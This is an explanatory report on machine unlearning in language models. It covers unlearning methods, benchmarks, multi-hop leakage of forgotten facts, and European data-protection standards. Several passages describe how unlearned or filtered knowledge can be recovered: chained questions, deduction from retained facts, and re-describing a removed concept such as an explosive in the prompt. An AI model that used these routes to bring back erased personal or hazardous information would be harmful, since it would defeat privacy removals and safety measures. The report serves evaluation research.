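# Knowledge leakage through multi-hop reasoning after unlearning in language models

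## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn a fact, and how is it usually tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model picks up facts as it learns to predict text, and these facts are spread over billions of numerical weights, so nobody can delete one like a row in a database. Most unlearning methods instead adjust the weights until the model stops giving the answer, and researchers usually check the result by asking for the fact directly. Leakage through multi-hop reasoning occurs when the model fails that direct question but still reveals the fact, either through a question that uses it as one of several steps or through other facts that imply it.

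### Why developers want removal, and what would count as success

The demand for unlearning began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, but a model that has learned someone's details from a web page can repeat them to anyone who asks. Copyright added to the demand. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang et al., 2024) points to lawsuits such as Tremblay v. OpenAI, which could force developers to remove protected books or articles from a finished model. Hazardous knowledge became a concern later. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often trick a model into answering. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) argues that unlearning is safer because a model cannot disclose knowledge it does not have.

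The standard setting divides the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_F$, which the unlearning method must remove, and a retain set $D_R$, on which the model should behave as before. Unlearning is usually considered perfect if the resulting model behaves like the retrained baseline, a model trained from scratch on $D_R$ alone.

Training the baseline and deploying it would solve the problem exactly, but a large model costs too much to retrain for every request. Requests also keep arriving. Lee and colleagues read the European rule as giving a developer 30 days per request, and note that two requests made 31 days apart therefore cannot share one round of removal. Researchers are therefore interested in approximate methods, which change the finished model with a comparatively small amount of further training.

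Researchers can create a baseline with little computation by using material that the model has not seen before. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model (train it a little further) on the forget and retain sets together, and another copy on the retain set only. The second copy serves as the retrained baseline. Even a model that has forgotten perfectly can score above zero, because it can get some of the words right by guessing sensibly. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, on questions about news articles, the model scored 63.9 before unlearning and the baseline scored 33.1, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. For knowledge that a model acquired in its original training, such as virology or the career of a famous novelist, no baseline is available with so little computation, so testers mostly compare the model before and after unlearning.

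### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the method as a loss to minimise:

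$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

This loss has no lower limit. Even when the probability of an answer is already close to zero, the next step can change the model as much as the last one did. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon drops to nothing and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

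Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better of the two. NPO keeps only the bad answer of each pair, and the bad answers are those in the forget set:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

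Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $r$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{ref}$. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$, so the multiplier is 1 and NPO begins identically to gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ and the multiplier fall towards 0, so an answer that the model has stopped giving barely changes the weights. If $\beta$ shrinks towards 0, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

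*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more effectively than the gentler method, though it also does damage beyond that data.

Preference training towards "I don't know" trains the model to give that reply in place of the forgotten answer. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) pairs each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of the reply and trains on these pairs together with retain data. Other researchers use DPO itself, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. The loss in *TOFU*'s version rewards the refusal but does not directly require removing the old answer from the weights.

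To unlearn with task vectors, the researcher first trains the model further on the forget set until it overfits, then measures how much each weight has changed. Subtracting these changes from the original weights should move the model in the direction opposite to learning the forget set.

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge. It acts on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. One part of the RMU loss disturbs the activations on hazardous texts, and the other keeps the activations on harmless texts close to those of the original model.

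Gradient ascent and NPO have no such second part, so researchers usually add one by training on retain data at the same time. They either continue ordinary training on the retain set or penalise the model when its predictions there drift from the original model's. In Lee and colleagues' news test, gradient ascent alone scored 0.0 on both the forget and the retain questions, so the model had stopped working. With the penalty on drift, the retain score recovered to 44.8, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. But the penalty also preserved some of the knowledge the model was meant to lose, and the forget score rose to 50.2, well above the retrained baseline's 33.1.

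### Facts, hops and bridge entities

To say precisely what a question asks for, researchers write facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Two facts about a novel serve as an example:

- (The Shining, author, Stephen King)
- (The Shining, protagonist, Jack Torrance)

A hop is a step from one entity to another through a single fact. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one hop. The question gives the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the object. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two hops, from Torrance to the novel and from the novel to King. In this second question, *The Shining* is the bridge entity, the unnamed entity that joins the two facts, and the model has to find it before it can answer.

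Suppose the first triple is the target fact, the one to be forgotten. The single-hop question tests only this fact. The two-hop question also depends on it, but starts from a different point. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate a model that denies knowing the answer when asked directly but answers "King" when asked through Torrance. Deep unlearning is a stricter goal than making the model fail such questions, because it also requires removing enough other facts that the target can no longer be inferred.

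### What the standard benchmarks ask

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, tests whether a model can forget facts about invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 create 200 of them, each with a birthplace, parents' occupations, a genre, awards and book titles, and write 20 questions and answers about each. A model is fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, and it is easy to make a baseline by fine-tuning a model without the pairs to be forgotten.

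The scoring is more careful than a count of right answers. For each question $q$, the truth ratio compares the probability of a set $A$ of five false answers with that of a reworded true answer $\tilde a$, with an adjustment for length in tokens:

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A low ratio means that the model still favours the true answer, even if it no longer states it. Maini and colleagues compute these ratios across the whole forget set for both the unlearned model and the baseline, then test whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. They call the resulting p-value "forget quality", and a high value means that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and the baseline. None of the four methods in the original TOFU experiments reached a p-value of 0.05 on the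 smallest forget set, and on larger ones the models that scored well had become unusable. Later multi-hop work, including *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses "forget quality" for a simpler measure, which is one minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it on the same questions. This report uses the later meaning from here on.

TOFU's questions are direct. The instructions to GPT-4 required every question to include the author's full name. A typical question, "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?", names the subject and the relation and asks for the object. Some questions are looser, such as those about what an author plans next, but they also name the author.

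MUSE, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, uses real documents instead of invented people. Its two forget sets are BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. The benchmark applies six criteria. The model should not continue a forgotten passage word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the passage was in its training data. An outsider can sometimes detect this because the model's prediction error on the passage is unusually low or, after poor unlearning, unusually high. The model should also keep its other knowledge, and unlearning should work on large forget sets and over several successive removals.

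Of MUSE's six criteria, only question answering tests facts directly. GPT-4 wrote the questions from short excerpts, one excerpt at a time, so they rarely connect distant facts. For example, the answer to "What position has Stuart McDonald MP been appointed to?" is the object of a single triple. None of the six criteria tests whether a model can still reach the content through a chain of facts.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests the unlearning of whole fields rather than individual facts. Li and colleagues had experts write 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. (The first release, announced in Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, had 4,157 questions, a number that later papers still cite.) The unlearning method trains the model on related papers and documents, not on the questions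 themselves. The benchmark then measures how far the model's accuracy falls, where 25% is the level of pure guessing. CUT, the unlearning method of the first release, lowered the biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3%.

Among the benchmarks said to test one fact at a time, WMDP fits that description least well, because some of its cybersecurity questions require the model to reason about a piece of code. But the code is given in the question, so this differs from combining two remembered facts. WMDP also does not vary the number of hops needed to reach a given piece of knowledge.

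RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), by Jin and colleagues, has the widest range of question forms of the four benchmarks. According to Shah and colleagues' comparison, it covers 200 real targets with 13,131 test items and supplies neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus. The items include fill-in-the-blank sentences, ordinary questions, adversarial prompts meant to draw out the answer, and questions about neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. This variety makes RWKU harder to pass than a fixed list of plain questions. However, Shah and colleagues found no multi-hop evaluation in RWKU, TOFU, MUSE or WMDP.

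More recent papers mostly agree. Qian and colleagues (2026) describe existing benchmarks as mainly single-hop and list MUSE and WMDP as having no multi-hop reasoning. They say TOFU has a "limited" amount, whereas Shah and colleagues say it has none, probably because some of TOFU's biographical questions are loosely defined. The original designs remain in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as its makers did and calls it the field's de facto testbed, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures hazardous knowledge by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP.

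### From a failed question to a missing fact

What such a test shows depends on what it means for a model to know a fact. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) states the common working definition: a model knows a fact if it predicts the correct object when given the subject and relation, and it has unlearned the fact once it can no longer do so. This definition is convenient because anyone can check it with one question, but it also means that failing a single-hop question counts as unlearning by definition.

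Li and colleagues explicitly draw the stronger conclusion that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. As further evidence, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right option off a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance on models that had undergone CUT. An automated search for adversarial prompts, run on one biology and one cybersecurity question, also failed to recover the answers. Both results are evidence against the model merely withholding its answers. But both checks look for answers to the same questions, and neither tests whether the model can reach the missing fact by reasoning from another one.

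Maini and colleagues warned from the start that an algorithm might change the model's output only near a particular query, creating a "false promise of unlearning". Their warning covered other phrasings and other questions in general, but the benchmarks that followed mostly tested other phrasings. A developer who has to certify a removal therefore tends to have little evidence beyond low single-hop scores, and can easily infer from the model's failure on the direct question that the information is gone.

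## How can an unlearned fact come back through other facts, and when is that a failure?

When an unlearned fact leaks through a multi-hop question, the likely cause is residual knowledge, meaning information about the fact that is still in the model's weights. But if the developer chose to keep other facts that imply the unlearned one, the model can infer it even after perfect erasure. Papers on unlearning often treat these two kinds of leakage alike, although a better unlearning method would prevent only the first.

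### One family, six facts

Suppose a model has learned these facts about an invented novelist and her family:

1. (Mira Tolland, mother, Dana Orrell)
2. (Dana Orrell, birthplace, Quellby)
3. (*The Tin Harbour*, author, Mira Tolland)
4. (Mira Tolland, twin sister, Lena Tolland)
5. (Lena Tolland, mother, Dana Orrell)
6. (Mira Tolland, birthplace, Quellby)

The novelist asks the developer to make the model forget who her mother is. The developer unlearns fact 1, the target, and keeps the other five. When testers ask who Mira Tolland's mother is, the model no longer names anyone.

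Facts 4 to 6 complicate matters, so this paragraph uses only the first three. From these, a tester can build two chained questions on the target. "What is the birthplace of Mira Tolland's mother?" uses fact 1 and then fact 2, so the target is the first link. Choi and colleagues ask a question of the same form about the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive, which runs from Tesla to Elon Musk and from Musk to Pretoria. "Who is the mother of the author of *The Tin Harbour*?" uses fact 3 and then fact 1, so the target is the last link, as it is when Shah and colleagues ask for the author of the book about Jack Torrance.

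The position of the target changes what a correct answer reveals. The answer to the question about the novel is Dana Orrell, the name the novelist wanted the model to forget. The answer to the question about the birthplace is Quellby, which comes from fact 2, a fact the developer meant to keep. A correct answer to the birthplace question suggests that the model still connects Mira with Dana, but it doesn't tell the user the mother's name.

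Testers read such answers as residual knowledge because the retrained baseline should fail both chained questions, apart from lucky guesses. That baseline is trained from scratch on facts 2 and 3, which don't lead from Mira to Dana. If the unlearned model keeps answering correctly, it must be using something the baseline lacks, probably a trace of fact 1 that unlearning left behind.

When facts 4 to 6 are put back, facts 4 and 5 together imply fact 1, because twins have the same mother. A baseline trained on facts 2 to 6, without the target, therefore has enough information to name Dana Orrell, even in reply to the direct question. That information is also enough for both chained questions, because the model can go from Mira to Lena and from Lena to Dana. Fact 6 opens an easier route to one of them, since a model may use Mira's birthplace to guess that her mother comes from the same town.

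| Question | Facts it normally uses | Baseline trained on facts 2 and 3 | Baseline trained on facts 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Mira Tolland's mother? | 1 | Should fail | Could deduce it from 4 and 5 |
| What is the birthplace of Mira Tolland's mother? | 1, then 2 | Should fail | Could use 4, 5 and 2, or guess from 6 |
| Who is the mother of the author of *The Tin Harbour*? | 3, then 1 | Should fail | Could use 3, 4 and 5 |

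The last column lists what can be deduced from the facts, though a model may not combine them unaided. A user can still ask for Mira's twin, then for Lena's mother, and draw the conclusion. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes this danger with another invented family, where the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model forgets this but still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, an adversary who extracts those two facts can deduce the target. The paper calls unlearning superficial, as opposed to deep, if it removes the target but leaves such supporting facts in place. Such deductions can be wrong if the rule behind them has exceptions. Here the rule is that a man's child is also his wife's child, which would be false if the wife were a stepmother.

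A right answer to a chained question therefore doesn't, alone, show that an unlearning method failed. The tester also has to know what the baseline would have answered. With invented facts, the tester can train a baseline and find out, but a single run proves little because training involves chance. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that two models trained on the same data may respond quite differently to the same prompt.

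For facts from a model's original training, retraining a model without the fact as a baseline is too expensive, so the tester has to argue that the answer can't be reached without the unlearned fact. This is hard to argue for the Jack Torrance question. Many texts about *The Shining* presumably mention King and Torrance together, so a model trained without any statement of who wrote the novel might still connect the two.

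### What "removed" can mean

Shah and colleagues define removal as matching the retrained baseline, and conclude that the unlearned model should fail to name the author of *The Shining*. This follows only if nothing else in the training data reveals the author. In their running example, the forget set includes one question-and-answer pair about the novel and one about Stephen King's wife. If a developer deleted two such pairs from a large collection of web text and retrained, the new model could almost certainly still name the author.

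Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, though unlearning researchers usually use one word for both. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's weights, while suppression makes particular content less likely to appear in the model's output. They argue that neither guarantees the other. In the example of the novelist's family, if the model fails the direct question but names Dana Orrell through the novel because fact 1 is still in its weights, the developer has partly suppressed the fact without removing it. If the model has lost fact 1 but recovers it through the twin sister, the developer has removed the fact without suppressing it. Telling the novelist that her data was gone would be false in the first case and true in the second, but she would have reason to complain in both.

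Removal without suppression has happened in a real model. CommonCanvas generates images from text, and its makers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The training set has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so Bogen and colleagues treat CommonCanvas as a kind of retrained baseline for removing those pictures. But the set does include personal photographs in which the character appears, taken at places such as Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a picture that resembles him. One picture can't show how often this happens, but it refutes the idea that a model trained without the forbidden data cannot reproduce its content.

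Personal information can also come back when the model, unlike in the novelist's case, holds no fact about the person that implies it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes a person's records and retrains the model from scratch on data that still includes records of similar people. When a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model generalises from the other people's records to reveal something about the person's health. The inference is statistical and may be wrong, but the developer could not prevent it by deleting more of the person's data, because none is left.

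### Rebuilding what a model never learned

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use this weakness to argue generally against relying on unlearning to control what a model can do. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine axioms. The six axioms in their example are ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger. A big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

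Suppose the developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers and manages to unlearn the concept perfectly. All six axioms are still there, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can now describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. This works through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a concept or a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ the forbidden material, the user is looking for a prompt such that

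$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X)$$

Given the right introduction, the unlearned model responds to the forbidden material much as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, and use the term both for knowledge a model once had and for knowledge it never had. In their more worrying example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, but a user describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name. If the model reasons well enough and still knows enough chemistry, it can work out a recipe.

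The argument depends on a comparison with the retrained baseline, a model that never saw the forbidden data. By the usual definition, no unlearning method can do better than this baseline. If users can rebuild the knowledge even in that model, they can rebuild it after any kind of unlearning, and imperfect methods will only make it easier. This step is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how often users would succeed in practice, and Shumailov and colleagues offer worked examples rather than measurements.

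The argument also applies better to some kinds of knowledge than others. A tiger is a combination of features, and a chemical procedure may follow from general principles, but the name of somebody's mother is arbitrary. General knowledge cannot lead to the name Dana Orrell, and a user who could write it into the prompt would already have the answer. To rebuild such a fact, the user needs specific supporting facts such as 4 and 5.

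But not all of these have to come from the model. Suppose the developer also removes fact 4, that Mira has a twin. A fan who has read about the twin in an interview with the novelist only has to ask the model who Lena Tolland's mother is. How much the developer would need to remove therefore depends on what users already know, which the developer can't check.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want a model to be unable to do something, such as help develop a bioweapon, need to filter the model's inputs and outputs as well as use unlearning. They don't consider filters a full solution, partly because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. Their argument explicitly excludes privacy requests.

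### How much ought to be forgotten

Some researchers want unlearning to remove only the influence of the data. This is the clearest standard, because the developer can stop once the model matches the retrained baseline. It is also the fairest to other people in the data. Fact 5 might come from a page about Lena, who hasn't asked for anything to be deleted, and the novelist has no obvious claim to its deletion. Bogen and colleagues consider someone who objects that a company used their data without consent. They suggest that, for this complaint, it may not matter if the model can still make inferences about the person from data that the company processed with proper consent.

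The main objection to this standard is that a model can meet it and still reveal the information. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing training data may create the false impression that a model can no longer output the information. The standard is also ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which data to remove, and each choice produces a different baseline. If a person asks an image-model developer to delete their pictures, the request might cover only pictures of them alone, or family photographs as well, or even pictures with them in the background.

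If the main concern is harm, it makes more sense to require that nobody can get the information from the model by any route. The novelist's mother is equally exposed whether the model recalls her name or deduces it, and a working recipe is just as useful to an attacker either way. Li and colleagues' argument for unlearning hazardous knowledge, that a model cannot disclose what it does not have, depends on a standard like this.

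Taken literally, though, the demand has no natural limit. In the tiger example, the developer would have to remove stripes, and the model would lose zebras as well. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. A developer could remove everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue. This would probably work, but it would destroy far more than intended. Even that much removal might not be enough if users can describe the missing concept in their prompts.

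Most work on multi-hop leakage takes a position somewhere in between, often without defending it. Choi and colleagues expect the loss of a fact to spread to the chained questions that contain it. In their dataset, any chained question that combines a fact to forget with a fact to keep counts as one the model should fail. They concede that how many hops to unlearn may be debatable, as may whether some multi-hop knowledge should be unlearned at all, because facts are so interconnected that the loss could spread widely. In their own study, they base these choices on the dataset. Shah and colleagues leave part of the decision to the model they are testing. Before unlearning, they use it to judge whether each related fact should be forgotten along with the person. Wu and colleagues choose a fixed list of logical rules and require that the target can no longer be derived from the remaining facts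 by those rules, with as little other loss as possible.

These compromises are attractive because a tester can check them and a developer can hope to meet them without ruining the model. But the line they draw is somewhat arbitrary, and depending on where it falls, the model may lose information about other people. To block the deduction about Mira, the developer must remove fact 4 or fact 5. If fact 5 goes, the model can no longer answer a harmless question about Lena's mother, and if fact 4 goes, it loses the information that Mira has a twin. Wu and colleagues note that there can be several minimal sets of facts whose removal blocks a deduction. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one, so the developer has to decide whose information to remove.

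In practice, the disagreement is mostly about deduction. If the model has only the first three facts and no other path to Dana Orrell, but still names her as the mother of the novel's author, the unlearning has failed by all of these standards, because the data still has an influence, the information is still accessible, and the target is a link in the chain. If the model also has facts 4 and 5, the same answer may be acceptable to someone who cares about influence and unacceptable to someone who cares about access. A benchmark that counts this answer as a failure is applying the access standard rather than the influence standard.

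### What European data protection law asks

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the European right to deletion. According to Bogen and colleagues, machine-learning researchers commonly take this right to cover trained models as well as their training data, but how it applies to models is still debated. If it covered only the stored data, a developer could comply with the novelist's request without changing the model, and neither chained questions nor deductions would matter.

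European case law also includes a standard based on access. In 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google had to suppress certain results at a person's request when somebody in the EU searched for that person's name, but the underlying data did not necessarily have to be deleted. A search by name is rather like a single-hop question, and a user who searches for something else may still find the same page. The comparison with language models is loose, but it suggests that European law does not always require every indirect route to be closed.

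A model trained on personal data falls outside the GDPR if it counts as anonymous. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, requires two likelihoods to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts that person's data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so regulators may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach.

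This test applies to indirect questions too. If an ordinary user can get Dana Orrell's name by asking about her daughter's novel, the model has a problem, whether it recalled the name or deduced it. Dana and Mira both still appear in the training data. The EDPB also cautions that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. Its open-ended list of examples includes reconstructing training data and finding out whether someone's record was part of it, but not multi-hop questions. By the same reasoning, a good single-hop score is evidence only about single-hop questions.

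But this is a test of anonymity, not erasure. A model that fails it contains personal data, so its developer must continue to comply with the GDPR. The developer may still have properly handled a particular erasure request under Article 17, because a company can lawfully hold personal data about many people after erasing one person's data.

The EDPB released newer draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), for public consultation from 7 July to 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version should replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft does not resolve the dispute over Article 17, because the EDPB states that it gives no guidance on provisions that require erasure. The draft is still relevant to models because,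 under the 2024 opinion, regulators should consult the board's latest anonymisation guidelines when they assess one. The board has also issued guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which cover matters such as the legal basis for collecting the data, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

One of the draft's three criteria, "No Inference", comes close to the distinction between residual knowledge and deduction. Data meets this criterion if nobody can use it to draw a specific and meaningful inference about an identifiable person. An inference is not meaningful if it comes from general knowledge or from information about the population at large. For example, somebody might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor.

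When nobody can trace how an inference about a person arose, the EDPB proposes comparing results produced with and without that person's data. Let $D$ be the original data, $D'$ the same data without anything relating to the person, and $A$ the process that turns the data into the result under assessment. The inference depends on the person's data if it works only from $A(D)$, but not if it works equally well from $A(D)$ and $A(D')$. When the result is a trained model, $A(D')$ is a retrained baseline.

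Unlearning researchers normally use a different baseline, which leaves out only the forget set. For the novelist, that is fact 1. The EDPB's comparison leaves out everything relating to her, so facts 3, 4 and 6 go as well. Only facts 2 and 5 remain, and neither mentions Mira. A model trained on them could not name her mother, so the deduction through the twin sister depends on Mira's data and would violate the criterion. An unlearned model could thus match the researchers' baseline exactly and still fail the EDPB's criterion. Failing one criterion does not settle whether the data is anonymous, and the EDPB then calls for further analysis.

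The fan who already knows about the twin is a harder case. The EDPB wants assessors to take outside information into account, and with it the fan can reach Dana Orrell from fact 5 alone. The inference works equally well from $A(D')$, so by the comparison it does not depend on Mira's data. But it comes from her sister's record, which is hardly information about the population at large.

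## Can a model still answer a chained question after one of its links has been unlearned?

A model can often still answer a chained question after one of its links has been unlearned. In what they believe was the first study of this question, Choi and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn single facts and found that they still ranked the right answer first for most of the chained questions built on those facts. Two later benchmarks, which used different questions and models, also suggest that models often keep this ability. How much of it remains depends heavily on the measure and on how well the models forgot the links.

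### From an editing benchmark to an unlearning test

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model instead of removing it, for example by giving a company a new chief executive. Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE in 2023 to test whether such edits also change answers that depend on the edited fact. A model that names the new chief executive should also give that person's birthplace when asked where the company's chief executive was born. Each item in MQuAKE contains a chain of two to four facts from Wikidata (a public database of triples), one or more edits to the chain, and questions about the single facts and the whole chain.

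To turn this into an unlearning test, Choi and colleagues discarded the edits, kept the original facts, and divided all the distinct triples into a forget set and a retain set. The largest forget set contains a tenth of the triples, with 1,046 single-hop questions and 1,036 multi-hop questions. The multi-hop questions average 2.3 hops, and usually only one hop is a fact to forget. The main results come from a forget set half this size, with 523 facts. The retain set also has chained questions, which measure how much unlearning harms chained reasoning in general.

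The conversion puts any triple that occurs in more than two chained questions into the retain set's training data. A triple such as (France, continent, Europe) can complete many chains, so it is probably among the facts that the model can be trained on during unlearning. As a side effect, the links to forget are mostly more specific facts, and the last steps that many chains share stay intact or even get stronger.

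The main measure is probing accuracy. The tester scores each question 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer and 0 if not, then averages the scores across all relations. Choi and colleagues also report how much of the correct answer appears in the model's written reply.

These two measures can differ widely. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had a probing accuracy of 98.1% on the chained questions, but its written replies scored only 29.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. Probing accuracy is therefore a good way to detect residual knowledge, but it poorly predicts what an ordinary user will read. Choi and colleagues are referring to probing accuracy when they write that correct answers could still be "extracted" for 90.0% of the chained questions after unlearning.

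### What happened to the links and the chains

Choi and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. Used alone, all three failed on chained questions because they severely damaged the whole model within one pass through the data. Gradient ascent cut Llama's probing accuracy to 10.3% on chained questions with an unlearned link, but also to 12.9% on those it should still have been able to answer. The written replies no longer contained any of the correct words.

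Training on retain data at the same time prevented this collapse. The combined loss is

$$L = \alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_r$$

where $L_f$ is the loss of the unlearning method, $L_r$ is the ordinary training loss on retain data and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The table gives probing accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for Llama and for Phi-3.5-Mini, an open model from Microsoft. All the methods in it include retain training.

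| Model and method | Direct, to forget | Chained, to forget | Direct, to keep | Chained, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 66.8 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 65.4 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| Llama, NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, before unlearning | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 34.9 | 80.9 | 65.8 | 85.3 |
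| Phi, DPO | 38.8 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 95.1 |
| Phi, NPO | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

With gradient ascent, Phi's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 34.9% on the single facts but only from 81.4% to 80.9% on the chains. With NPO, Llama's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on the single facts and from 98.1% to 90.0% on the chains.

These numbers would be impossible if the model needed the unlearned link to answer the chained question. It could then answer correctly only when that link had survived, apart from lucky guesses, so the share of correct chained answers should be no higher than the share of surviving links. It would usually be lower, because the other links can fail too.

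A little algebra gives the size of the discrepancy. Let $s$ be the share of links that survive, $A$ the accuracy on chained questions, and $g$ the share of broken chains that the model still gets right. Even if the model never fails on an intact chain, $A$ cannot exceed $s+(1-s)g$, so

$$g \geq \frac{A-s}{1-s}$$

For Phi with gradient ascent, this is $(0.809-0.349)/0.651$, or about 71%. For Llama with NPO, it is $(0.900-0.668)/0.332$, or about 70%. By this estimate, each model still favoured the right answer to at least about 70% of the chained questions whose link it had lost. The estimate is rough because it uses accuracy on the direct questions as the share of links that survived, and some facts occur in more chained questions than others.

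The 90% result for Llama is weaker evidence than it looks. After unlearning, Llama still ranked the right answer first for two thirds of the facts it should have forgotten, so most chains still had all their links. Choi and colleagues used a milder setting for Llama ($\alpha$ = 0.1) than for Phi ($\alpha$ = 0.4) because stronger unlearning damaged Llama's other knowledge. Phi forgot far more, so it is the better test, although its accuracy on the single facts it was meant to keep also dropped from 87.7% to 65.8%.

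The questions to keep serve as a baseline because they lose accuracy only through side effects. After gradient ascent, Phi was 31 percentage points less accurate on the direct questions to forget than on the direct questions to keep. For chained questions, the difference was only 4 points. For Llama with NPO, the difference was 28 points on direct questions and 5 on chained ones. Before unlearning, none of these differences exceeded 2 points. So unlearning had a small effect on the chained questions beyond its side effects.

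This comparison also helps explain why Phi's accuracy on the chains to forget rose after DPO, from 81.4% to 91.1%. Its accuracy on the chains to keep rose more, from 81.5% to 95.1%. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had seen too little of this kind of material before, and that the retain training therefore taught it the dataset while the unlearning removed facts.

When Llama unlearned more facts at once with NPO, its accuracy fell on both the chains to forget and the chains to keep. Accuracy on the chains to forget was 92.3% after the model unlearned 104 facts, 90.0% after 523 and 79.6% after 1,046. On the chains to keep, it was 96.7%, 95.4% and 84.1%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the larger forget sets probably damaged the model's knowledge in general, which lowered its accuracy on both kinds of chain.

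After gradient ascent, the overlap score for Phi's written replies on the chains to forget fell by about half, from 52.6 to 26.6, so a user would have seen far fewer correct answers than the probing accuracy suggests. Most of this drop was again general damage to the model, because the score on the chains to keep also fell, from 53.8 to 30.8. With NPO, the score for Llama's written replies to the chains barely changed, from 29.2 to 29.1.

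A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the right link. One question asks for the continent of a country connected with Castres Olympique, a French sports team. Before unlearning, Llama named the United Kingdom instead of France but still correctly answered "Europe". After unlearning by gradient ascent with retain training, it named France and gave the same continent. Choi and colleagues interpret the second reply as two-hop reasoning that unlearning failed to stop. That is plausible, but the first reply shows that a model can get the continent right with the wrong country.

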